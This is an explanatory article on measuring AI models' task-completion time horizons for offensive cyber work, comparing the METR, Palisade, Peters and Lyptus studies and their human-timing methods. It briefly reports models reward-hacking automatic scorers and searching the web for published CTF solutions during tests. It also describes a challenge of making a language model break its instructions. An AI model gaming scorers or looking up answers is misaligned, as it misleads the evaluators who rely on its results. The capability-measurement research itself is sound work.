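# Task-completion time horizons for offensive cyber work

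## How a task-completion time horizon is measured

A task-completion time horizon expresses an AI system's ability in human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person one hour, according to a curve fitted to its test results. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 for software work. Other researchers later applied it to offensive cyber work, which means finding weaknesses in programs and networks and exploiting them. They kept METR's procedure but changed the tasks, and often had to get the human completion times from a different source.

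The time horizon addresses a problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which AI researchers usually report progress. Suppose one model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark and another scores 40%. The first is better at that benchmark, but neither score shows much about what the model could do to a real system. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, lists other problems: benchmark tasks are often artificial; some designers keep only the problems that current models fail, which biases any comparison with people; and models reach the top of each new benchmark so quickly that no single one can rank a system from 2019 against a system from 2025. The time people take to complete tasks can serve as a common scale across benchmarks, provided someone has measured it.

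### Timing the people, then running the models

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

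A task's human baseline is the measured time a person takes to complete it. For HCAST, METR hired professionals with relevant experience, put them in the same computer environment that the models would use, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for success and for beating other people's times. Across all three sources, the paper uses more than 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. This average suits times that differ by multiples, because one very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary mean. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

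Then the models attempt the same tasks. Each model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and returns the output. It also has a token budget, which caps the number of tokens (word fragments) it may read and write in one attempt. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task and marked every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is a threshold representing human performance.

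A token budget that is too low shortens the measured horizon, because unfinished attempts count as failures. This had little effect in the 2025 paper because most models levelled off far below the cap, though all of them did better with more tokens. METR staff still check whether the budget is too low. They also look for reward hacks, which are runs where a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, and rescore them before fitting the curve.

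### The curve

At this point there is a table of tasks, each with a human time and a model's passes and failures. The next step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

p = sigmoid(slope × (log2 horizon − log2 task time))

Here p is the predicted probability that the model completes the task. Task time is how long the task takes humans. Horizon is the model's 50% horizon, in the same units, and slope is a positive number that sets how fast predicted success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting sets the horizon and slope for each model so that the curve matches its passes and failures as closely as possible. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the sigmoid's input is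 zero and p is 50%, which is why it is called the 50% horizon.

For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the input to the sigmoid is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the predicted chance of success is about 77%. A 4-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the input is −1.2 and the predicted chance is about 23%. The table compares this model with one that has the same horizon and twice the slope.

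| Human time for the task | Distance from the horizon | Predicted success at slope 0.6 | Predicted success at slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 doublings shorter | 77% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 1 doubling shorter | 65% | 77% |
| 1 hour | none | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% | 8% |
| 8 hours | 3 doublings longer | 14% | 3% |

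The two models have the same 50% horizon, but the second succeeds much more often on short tasks and very rarely on tasks that take a full day. Each model's curve also gives horizons at other success rates. The first model's 80% horizon, for example, is about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm in their formula. The base affects the value of the slope (0.6 per doubling is about 0.87 with natural logarithms) but not the horizon.

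Many tasks come in families of near-duplicates, such as building crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one can usually do the others. The regression therefore weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n.

### Why human time, and what it costs

The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many educational tests. In its standard two-parameter form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

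p = sigmoid(question slope × (ability − question difficulty))

which looks almost the same. The difference is where the difficulty comes from. Item response theory learns it from the results: a question is hard if few test-takers get it right. METR fixes it in advance, as the logarithm of the human time. It also gives each model its own slope, where the standard form gives one to each question.

This method gives a model's horizon in minutes or hours instead of an abstract ability score, and the result does not shift when researchers add another model to the comparison. But it assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, which is not guaranteed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption and used flexible curves and item response theory to refit METR's data, which by then covered 228 tasks and 26 AI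 systems. The relationship was close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that flat range, tasks that take a person much longer are hardly any harder for a model, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The baselines may be part of the reason. METR's staff watched 50 recordings and saw that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Fithian recommends diagnostic plots alongside any horizon, particularly for new benchmarks that adopt the method. The cyber studies fall into this group.

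The human times also depend on who does the tasks. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's code repositories to the code's maintainers and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times and not the maintainers', so a one-hour horizon is best read as one hour for a competent person unfamiliar with the project. This may be less of a drawback for hacking than for office work, since an outside attacker is usually unfamiliar with the system too.

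Another bias arises because METR averages the times of successful attempts only. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of attempts succeed, so the people who finished were probably the faster ones, which makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues also computed a horizon for the humans themselves, who were paid for up to eight hours per task, and got about an hour and a half. They attribute this to the pay scheme, which rewarded giving up early and moving on to something easier. That is plausible, but "as good as a person with eight hours" is still a poor description of an eight-hour horizon.

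### What a horizon is not

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, explains that the hours in a time horizon are how long a task takes a human, used as a gauge of its difficulty. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that a model works for two hours or can run unattended for that long. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people.

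A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model completes every two-hour task half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On a particular task, a model may therefore succeed nearly always or nearly never, rather than about half the time.

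METR's measure is meant to capture long tasks in which each step depends on what the earlier ones revealed, as when someone debugs a complex system and every fix exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish within an hour. The same applies to searching an enormous text for a few details.

### From horizons to a doubling time

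To measure how horizons have changed over time, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, the number of days or months the horizon takes to double.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, an increase of nearly twelve doublings. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeated the whole calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs.

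The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, every model's horizon rises together, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the entire calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the test did not cover.

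Forecasts also depend more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at the rate they assume. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be about seven months later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

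Errors in human completion times can distort the trend when they differ between short and long tasks. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs whose human times are annotators' estimates, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. Their own tasks gave 143 days for models from 2024. The likely cause of the difference is that the times used for the easiest bugs were too low. When the researchers paid contractors to fix a few of the bugs, those in the category "under 15 minutes", which the analysis had entered as 3.9 minutes, took about 33 minutes on average, while the estimates for bugs of one to four hours were about right. Weak models pass mostly easy tasks, so understating the times for those tasks lowers weak models' horizons most and makes the trend steeper. Any cyber estimate based on guessed times could have the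 same kind of error, in either direction.

### Later task suites and their ceiling

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision that added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and moved the testing to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some models' horizons changed even though the models had not. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. These shifts made the trend since 2023 steeper, cutting the doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to the new tasks having a slightly different spread of difficulty. Most of the tasks were the same in both versions, so horizons from two suites that share no tasks may be even harder to compare.

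The larger worry was the shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of the 31. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and did not take the exact figure literally. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its measurements page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

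The newest version was published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The 16-hour limit applies to the earlier suite. The times people would need for the new tasks are again at least partly estimated, so measurements based on them carry some of the same uncertainty.

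### Cyber tasks and their vocabulary

METR's task suite includes HCAST, which has contained cybersecurity tasks from the beginning, so a general software horizon already includes a small amount of hacking. Some of the people METR timed were security professionals, though they had less experience on average than the software engineers. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* raises the possibility that models did poorly on tasks of two to four hours because Anthropic was wary of training on cybersecurity. This is a guess, and it makes sense only if many of the tasks of that length are cyber tasks.

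Some of these tasks are capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), security exercises in which the player exploits a weakness, say in a website or an encrypted file, to recover a hidden string called the flag. Kwa and colleagues list CTFs among the areas where newer models clearly outperformed older ones, though they could still be clumsy. In one exercise, the models had to open a file in an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified it immediately.

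CTFs suit the time-horizon method unusually well because a flag is either right or wrong, so a computer can mark thousands of runs without disputes over quality. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers there. Flags are also very easy to check, so CTF results may overstate how well models would do at real intrusion work, much of which has no flag to find.

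CTFs also provide human times, because organisers log when each team submits a flag. Researchers most often use the first blood time, which runs from the start of the competition, or the release of the challenge, until the first team solves it. This time is free to collect, whereas METR had to pay for its baselines by the hour. But it records the fastest team rather than a typical professional, and several people may have worked on the problem at once, both of which make a task look shorter than a baseline would. The clock also keeps running while a team works on other challenges, which makes the task look longer.

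## The first cyber estimates, from a live competition and public benchmarks

In 2025, two studies published a few weeks apart applied METR's method to hacking and produced estimates about tenfold apart. In May, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, put the 50% horizon at about one hour. In July, Sean Peters, a software engineer working alone, put it at six minutes. Both tested systems from the first half of that year, and newer models have long since passed both figures. The studies are still worth understanding for how they obtained human completion times without the resources to time professionals. Palisade took its times from competition logs, while Peters mostly estimated his, and that difference probably explains much of the gap.

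### A horizon from a live competition

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) is mainly about elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model by improving the software around it, rather than about measuring a horizon. Without elicitation, a model can look much weaker than it is. On InterCode-CTF, a set of beginner hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-4o originally scored 40%. Palisade raised that to 92% in five weeks by changing only the software around the model. Petrov and Volkov wanted outsiders to do this kind of work, so they opened two hacking competitions to AI entrants and offered prize money.

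The first competition, AI vs. Humans, was too easy to produce a horizon. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of its 20 challenges, and a model that passes nearly everything has no task length at which its success falls to half. The second was Cyber Apocalypse, which the training company Hack The Box holds every year. The 2025 event ran from 21 to 26 March and had 62 challenges. The 8,129 registered human teams had 18,369 players, and 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge. Two AI teams entered four agents.

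| Agent | Challenges solved, of 62 | Place on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 |
| Palisade, using Aider | 3 | 2,953 |
| Palisade, using its own React&Plan agent | 2 | 3,199 |

A security startup had spent about 500 hours developing CAI, which finished in roughly the top tenth of registered teams, or the top fifth of those that solved at least one challenge. Palisade's own agents did badly because about two thirds of the challenges involved connecting to an outside machine, and Palisade had not built its software for that.

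Petrov and Volkov measured human times using the rule that Hack The Box uses to rate its challenges. The clock starts when a participant first gets access to a challenge, by downloading its files or starting the server that runs it, and stops when the participant submits the flag. The median of these times is the challenge's length. They then applied the procedure of Kwa and colleagues to the lengths and the AI results, and estimated a 50% horizon of about one hour.

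The one-hour estimate depends on whose time is measured, because anyone could enter Cyber Apocalypse and the players ranged from casual to professional. Petrov and Volkov used a team's place on the leaderboard as a measure of its expertise and recalculated the horizon several times, each time counting a different share of the top teams as experts. The result changed but stayed within the same order of magnitude. Their text describes the headline figure as an hour of effort for a median participant, while the chart of the fitted curve gives the top 1% of human teams as the reference. Both can be right if the hour is the median time within that top 1%, which would be about 80 teams if the percentage counts all registered teams, or 40 if it counts only teams that solved at least one challenge. "Median participant" is misleading in either case, because these are elite players.

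Counting only successful attempts makes hard challenges look shorter than they are, as it does with METR's baselines. Using strong teams reduces this bias because they solve nearly everything.

The estimate is also a single data point, covering only the agents that competed during one week in March. An agent like CAI combines a model with months of engineering. Palisade could not calculate a doubling time because the estimate was not based on a series of models with release dates.

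### Elapsed time and working time

Palisade measures how long a challenge stayed open, which can be much longer than anyone worked on it. If a player opens a challenge at 10 p.m., works for 20 minutes, and solves it at 9 a.m. after another 30 minutes, the measured time is 11 hours for 50 minutes of work. Taking the median removes the effect of a few extreme cases, but not of habits that most players share, such as downloading all the files at the start. Teamwork has the opposite effect, making the measured time understate the total work, and the registered teams had 2.3 players on average.

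*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, June 2025) shows how large the error can get. It tested 12 models on 70 challenges from Crucible, a platform belonging to the security company Dreadnode, where the systems to attack are AI models. In the challenge bear4, the player has to find a message that makes a language model break its instructions. The challenge is not hard, since 148 of the 180 people who tried it succeeded, but their average time was 41.6 hours. The models that solved it needed between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes.

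Dawson and colleagues present gaps like this as a measure of the models' efficiency. The models are fast, but a puzzle that 82% of people solve is unlikely to take a full working week of effort. Other human times on the list can't be working time. The average for a challenge called brig1 is about 2,440 hours, which is more than 100 days without sleep. The times also don't match the challenges' difficulty. In a series called whatistheflag, 71% of people solved the first challenge, in 85 hours on average, and 56% solved the fourth, in 11.5 hours. Most likely, some people opened a challenge, gave up and came back days or months later. Because the times are means rather than medians, a few such people can raise them greatly.

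AIRTBench does not include a time horizon, and its human times would distort any horizon calculated from them. Under METR's formula, a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete a 41.6-hour task about 4% of the time. The leading models solved bear4 and its companion challenges in 70 to 100% of attempts. A curve fitted to those results using the 41.6-hour time would need a longer horizon or a flatter slope.

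Palisade's numbers should be much better than this, because its competition lasted days rather than months and Palisade used medians, probably of the times of people who were trying to win. But the error still goes in the same direction, because time spent away from a challenge makes both the task and the horizon look longer.

### Five datasets and mostly estimated times

Sean Peters published *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* in July 2025. He called it a rough research note, written mainly to learn, and paid for the model runs himself. He originally planned to collect submission times from the websites of past competitions, but most of the old pages were gone or inaccessible, and the benchmarks' creators did not reply. So he combined five sets of tasks and estimated most of the human times.

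| Dataset | Tasks | Range of human times | Content | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Very short terminal commands | Peters timed some and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Turning an English request into a command | Estimates with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | CTFs for high-school students | Estimates with AI help |
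| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | CTFs for university students | Estimates with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | CTFs from international competitions | First blood times |

This wide range of tasks is useful because the trend has to cover both GPT-2, which could do almost nothing, and the models of 2025. Peters wrote CyBashBench to fill the bottom of the range. Its tasks use commands that security professionals type often, and vary from writing a whole command to supplying one missing word. For NL2Bash, he estimated completion times for a few tasks by hand, had Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus estimate more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. He did the same for the two student CTF sets, with Cybench tasks as reference points. He says he relied more on the AI as the tasks got longer and harder, because he is a software engineer, not a security specialist.

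The long tasks require insight. In one Cybench task, a service stores keys and identifies them only by a compact fingerprint. The player has to find an input that makes the service treat a second key as already stored, which gives administrator access. The first team to solve the task took about 7.5 hours.

Each model got one attempt at each task. On the CTFs, it worked in an isolated computer with a limited number of tool calls, each of which sent a command and returned the result. The limit was 15 calls for InterCode-CTF and 25 for the other two. On the hardest Cybench task, this allowed one command for every hour the fastest human team took. The comparison is a little unfair because a command can run a long program, but the limit is still tight for work that is largely trial and error.

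Of the 552 tasks, 362 are command-line exercises of four minutes or less. All the tasks over ten minutes come from the 90 in NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Peters ran nine models and used seven of them for the trend, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The trend has no models between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because developers had withdrawn the ones he wanted, including GPT-4. He also scored GPT-2 and GPT-3 as zero on all the CTFs without running them, which he considered fair, and this is hard to dispute.

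### First blood times as a human clock

Cybench is the only one of the five datasets whose times come from logs of people solving the tasks. Peters also used it to anchor his estimates for the other CTFs, so its times matter more than its size of 40 tasks would suggest.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the tasks for *Cybench* from four competitions and had to reconstruct the first blood times differently for each. The best records came from SekaiCTF, which supplied 12 tasks. An automatic message announced every first solve, and the organisers had posted when they released each challenge, so the times run from release to solution. GlacierCTF, which supplied nine tasks, also announced first solves automatically but released every challenge at once, so its times run from the start of the competition.

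Another 17 tasks come from Cyber Apocalypse 2024, the previous year's edition of the event that Palisade used. Zhang and colleagues found no list of first solves, so they took the earliest solve among the eight teams that had solved every challenge and counted from the start of the competition. The times for the last two tasks, from HKCert, are based on chat messages. The organisers announced 32 minutes into the event that ten teams had solved one of them, and Zhang and colleagues used 32 minutes as its first blood time. The announcement for the other came after 4 hours 52 minutes. A second wave of challenges had come out about four hours in, and the task was labelled "easy", so they assumed that it belonged to the second wave and entered 52 minutes.

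For 27 of the 40 tasks, the clock starts when the competition does, even if nobody has looked at the challenge yet. This has little effect when hundreds of teams compete, since some team will usually start on each challenge right away, but with only eight teams, time spent on other challenges is more likely to inflate the measured time.

Even so, tasks with longer first blood times are usually harder for models too. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, their agent solved, at least once, 73% of the tasks with a first blood time of 11 minutes or less. Without hints, it solved none of the tasks with longer times. First blood times are a much poorer guide to how long an ordinary professional would take.

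Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in several live competitions. Their paper, *GPT-5 at CTFs*, published by Palisade in November, reports human solve times for Empties, a cryptography challenge that 32 of 368 teams solved. The fastest team took 25 minutes, the median was 5 hours 52 minutes and the mean was 8 hours 6 minutes. The median is 14 times the fastest, or first blood, time. The clock started when the organisers published the challenge, so the slower times include sleep and work on other problems, and a typical solver's working time lies between the first blood time and the median. A researcher could therefore defend any single estimate of the challenge's length from 25 minutes to six hours.

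Solve times in competitions also change from year to year. In an annual Hack The Box event, the median solve came 26 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after it in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The challenges, the players and their tools all changed in between, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. By 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams were using AI agents, so first blood times from such an event can't serve as a human baseline unless the organisers keep a separate division for people without AI.

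### Six minutes, doubling every five months

Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and that the horizon had been doubling roughly every five months. He also reported how well his curves fitted. For each model he gave McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares the fitted curve with a flat guess that gives every task the same chance of success:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the curve / log-likelihood of the flat guess)

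A value of 0 means knowing the human time does not help. His values were between 0.25 and 0.40, which researchers usually consider good for this statistic. The exponential trend through the seven horizons had an ordinary R² of 0.94.

These statistics support the shape of the curves, but they cannot show whether the six-minute horizon is correct. The curves depend on the logarithm of human time, so if every human time in the study were ten times too short, all the logarithms would shift by the same amount. The horizon would then also be ten times too short, but the pseudo-R², the doubling time and the R² of the trend would be unchanged.

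The trend also has a weakness at its early end. The line reaches six minutes in mid-2025 and doubles every five months, which implies a horizon of a few hundredths of a second in November 2019, when OpenAI released the full GPT-2. The shortest tasks in the study take about a second. Unless GPT-2 was well above the line, its horizon was extrapolated far below the length of any task it attempted. With only seven points, one such value can have a large effect on the slope.

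Peters was surprised that OpenAI's small model o4-mini scored slightly above the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He checked the logs, found no obvious errors in the grading or the test environment, and concluded that the most likely cause was chance, because with one attempt per task and few long tasks, a handful of lucky solves can change the order. A commenter on his LessWrong post was not surprised by the ranking, because o4-mini matches or beats o3 on most science and mathematics benchmarks, and suggested that reinforcement learning is cheaper and faster on small models.

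Another possible reason is that o4-mini graded its own answers on 362 of the 552 tasks, because Peters used it as the grader for the two command-line datasets. He lists noise from the AI grader as a limitation but does not mention self-grading. A single run cannot distinguish between the explanations, and Peters suggested five runs per model and more tasks of an hour or longer. The trend is unaffected because he left o4-mini out of it.

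The other known problems bias the horizon in both directions. The tasks were public, so the models had probably seen many of them in training, which raises the horizon. Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions and restricted their network access to stop it. But some tasks in the existing benchmarks were impossible to solve as supplied, and any that he missed would lower the horizon, as would the limits on tool calls.

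Peters extrapolated from his trend that the horizon could grow from six minutes to a full week in a little over five years. His five-month doubling time implies about 4.5 years, because a calendar week is 10,080 minutes, or 1,680 times six minutes, which takes 10.7 doublings. Reaching a week in five years would require a doubling time of 5.6 months, so rounding may explain part of the difference. A 40-hour working week, which is closer to how METR counts long tasks, would take 8.6 doublings, or 3.6 years.

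He also wrote that his five-month doubling time almost matches the seven months that METR found for software. Over the 4.5 years of his extrapolation, however, five-month doublings produce about eight times as much growth as seven-month doublings, even though the two rates look alike on a chart covering six years.

### Why one hour and six minutes

Peters's six-minute horizon was much shorter than METR's software horizon, which he put at about an hour. He suggested that hacking may be harder for models than programming, because an attacker often has to explore for a long time with little feedback and one wrong step can break the whole attack, while a programmer gets error messages and can try again. He also suggested that the human completion times he used may have been too short.

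Palisade's result counts against the first explanation. Its tasks were also hacking challenges, and many of the difficulties Peters describes apply equally to them, yet its horizon was about an hour. Peters should have found the longer horizon, because his best models came out in April and June 2025, after Palisade's competition in March. The remaining explanations are differences in measurement and perhaps in the particular challenges.

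The most obvious possible explanation for the gap between Peters's horizons and METR's is the human times he used. A commenter on LessWrong objected that first blood times record only the fastest team. Peters agreed, and added that he had used these times as his main anchor for the other CTF estimates, so the error could explain much of the gap. On Empties, the median team took 14 times as long as the fastest, which would be enough to cover the entire gap.

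The difference between the two sets of people probably does not explain the whole gap. Palisade's reference teams seem to have been the top 1%, so they were fast too, and the true difference is smaller than that between a winner and an average player. Peters's shorter times also have some independent support. Zhang and colleagues report that the InterCode-CTF tasks took the benchmark's creators 3.5 minutes on average, which is within the range of 10 seconds to 10 minutes that Peters gave. The creators may be quicker than strangers at tasks they selected, but they are unlikely to be ten times quicker on all of them.

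The remaining difference probably comes from the agents. CAI had 500 hours of development, while Peters gave each model a standard agent, one attempt and at most 25 tool calls. At Cyber Apocalypse, where the agents faced the same challenges in the same week, Palisade's three agents solved between two and five and CAI solved 20. If CAI had not competed, Palisade would have reported a much shorter horizon, and its estimate might now be the one that seems surprisingly low.

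If the first blood times made Peters's six-minute horizon too short, they also affect his five-month doubling time. The error would apply to his CTF tasks but much less to the short commands, some of which he timed himself. Correcting it would therefore lengthen the horizons of recent models, which depend on the CTFs, and leave GPT-2's almost unchanged. Roughly, raising only the latest horizons tenfold adds 3.3 doublings to the 13 or so between 2019 and 2025, which shortens the doubling time to about four months. Tighter limits on the agents could also make the measured doubling time too long, because stronger models have more use for extra tool calls.

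The 50% horizon on CTF challenges in spring 2025 was probably between several minutes and an hour, depending on the speed of the human used for comparison and how much work goes into the agent. Palisade's figure is the better guide to what a determined team could achieve with the models of that time. Only Peters's study estimates a trend, and his approximate growth rate deserves more confidence than his estimate of the horizon's length.

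By November 2025, part of Peters's test had already become too easy for the models. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench, the hardest dataset, on the first attempt. The best model in the original Cybench paper had solved 17.5% of the full set 15 months earlier. When a model solves this many of the hardest tasks, there are few failures left for estimating its 50% horizon.

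In the same update, Peters announced that he and his colleague Jack Payne would extend the work. They planned to run each model three to five times per task, add tasks built on vulnerabilities in real software, and pay a security expert for time estimates. They would check these estimates against first blood times where those existed. The extension led to a Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals. Lyptus is a nonprofit that grew partly out of Peters's grant project *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

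## The Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals

*Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, the extension published in spring 2026, put the 50% horizon of the best models at just over three hours, about thirty times the six minutes Peters found the year before. Better models account for only a small part of that increase. Even at the faster of the new study's two growth rates, horizons would have grown less than threefold in the eight months between the two studies' newest models. Most of the rest comes from changes in measurement, as Lyptus changed the human times, added new kinds of task and let the models work for longer.

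Extending the new trend back to mid-2025 gives the best models of that time a horizon of roughly an hour, which is close to Palisade's figure and about ten times Peters's own. This supports the suspicion that his first set of human times was too short, that his limits on the models were too tight, or both.

### Where the human times came from

Peters had planned to pay one security expert for time estimates, but ten practising professionals took part. In issue 452 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) describes the result as a new dataset of 291 tasks, with completion transcripts and with time estimates that the professionals calibrated.

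The professionals attempted some tasks themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (Miller, 2026) describes a human baseline study in which people and models worked on tasks of increasing length. Miller, who collaborated with Peters and Payne, had spent more than a decade at Offensive Security, which trains penetration testers.

The budget covered only a limited number of these baselines. Peters puts the cost of the cyber work at about $70,000, including about $10,000 for the professionals and another $10,000 for running the models. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, $10,000 buys 100 hours of a professional's time. That is plenty for commands that take a few seconds, but enough for only about 33 three-hour tasks. METR's 2025 baselines, by comparison, totaled 2,529 hours. Unless the dataset has only a few dozen long tasks, the professionals must have estimated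 how long many of them take.

Neither Clark nor The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, says how many tasks were timed and how many were estimated, or how the study treated attempts that professionals failed or gave up on. METR drops failed attempts, and its horizons rose by 28 to 47% when ErnestScribbler counted them. The same increase would raise Lyptus's 3.1 hours to between 4.0 and 4.6 hours. The treatment of failures matters most for the long tasks. With ten people and 291 tasks, few of the long ones can have had more than one or two attempts, so a single failure may leave no successful time and force the researchers to use an estimate.

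### How the task lengths changed

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the study, gives two times for each benchmark. The table shows them beside the 2025 ranges.

| Benchmark | Human times in Peters's 2025 study | Human times in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
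| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | not included | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | not included | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

The summary does not label the two figures. The larger is presumably for the longest task, but the smaller, 37 minutes, may be for a typical task rather than the shortest, because the fastest team finished the easiest task in Cybench in two minutes.

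The revision was uneven. The longest CyBashBench task became eleven times longer, and the longest tasks in NL2Bash and InterCode-CTF became four to five times longer, while NYU CTF Bench barely changed. Lyptus used fewer tasks than Peters had, but dropping tasks can't make the longest one longer, so these increases must come from new human times. Part of the reason may be the time people spend reading instructions, which METR's staff had noticed in their own recordings. On a one-command task, reading the instructions can easily take longer than typing the command.

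For Cybench, by contrast, Lyptus's maximum time was lower than the original. Zhang and colleagues recorded 24 hours 54 minutes for the hardest task, four times Lyptus's maximum. Either Lyptus left out the slowest tasks, or the professionals judged that they needed much less work than the competition times implied, which would be plausible if the competition clock had run overnight.

Assigning longer times to short tasks raises the horizons of weak models most, because those models pass few others. The Decoder reports a horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-2 in the new study, while Peters's 2025 trend line implied a few hundredths of a second. GPT-2's abilities haven't changed, but the higher starting point makes growth since 2019 look considerably slower.

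### Tasks built on real vulnerabilities

In the 2025 study, every task longer than ten minutes was a competition puzzle designed to be solvable and interesting. CVE-Bench and CyberGym instead use flaws that developers accidentally left in real software.

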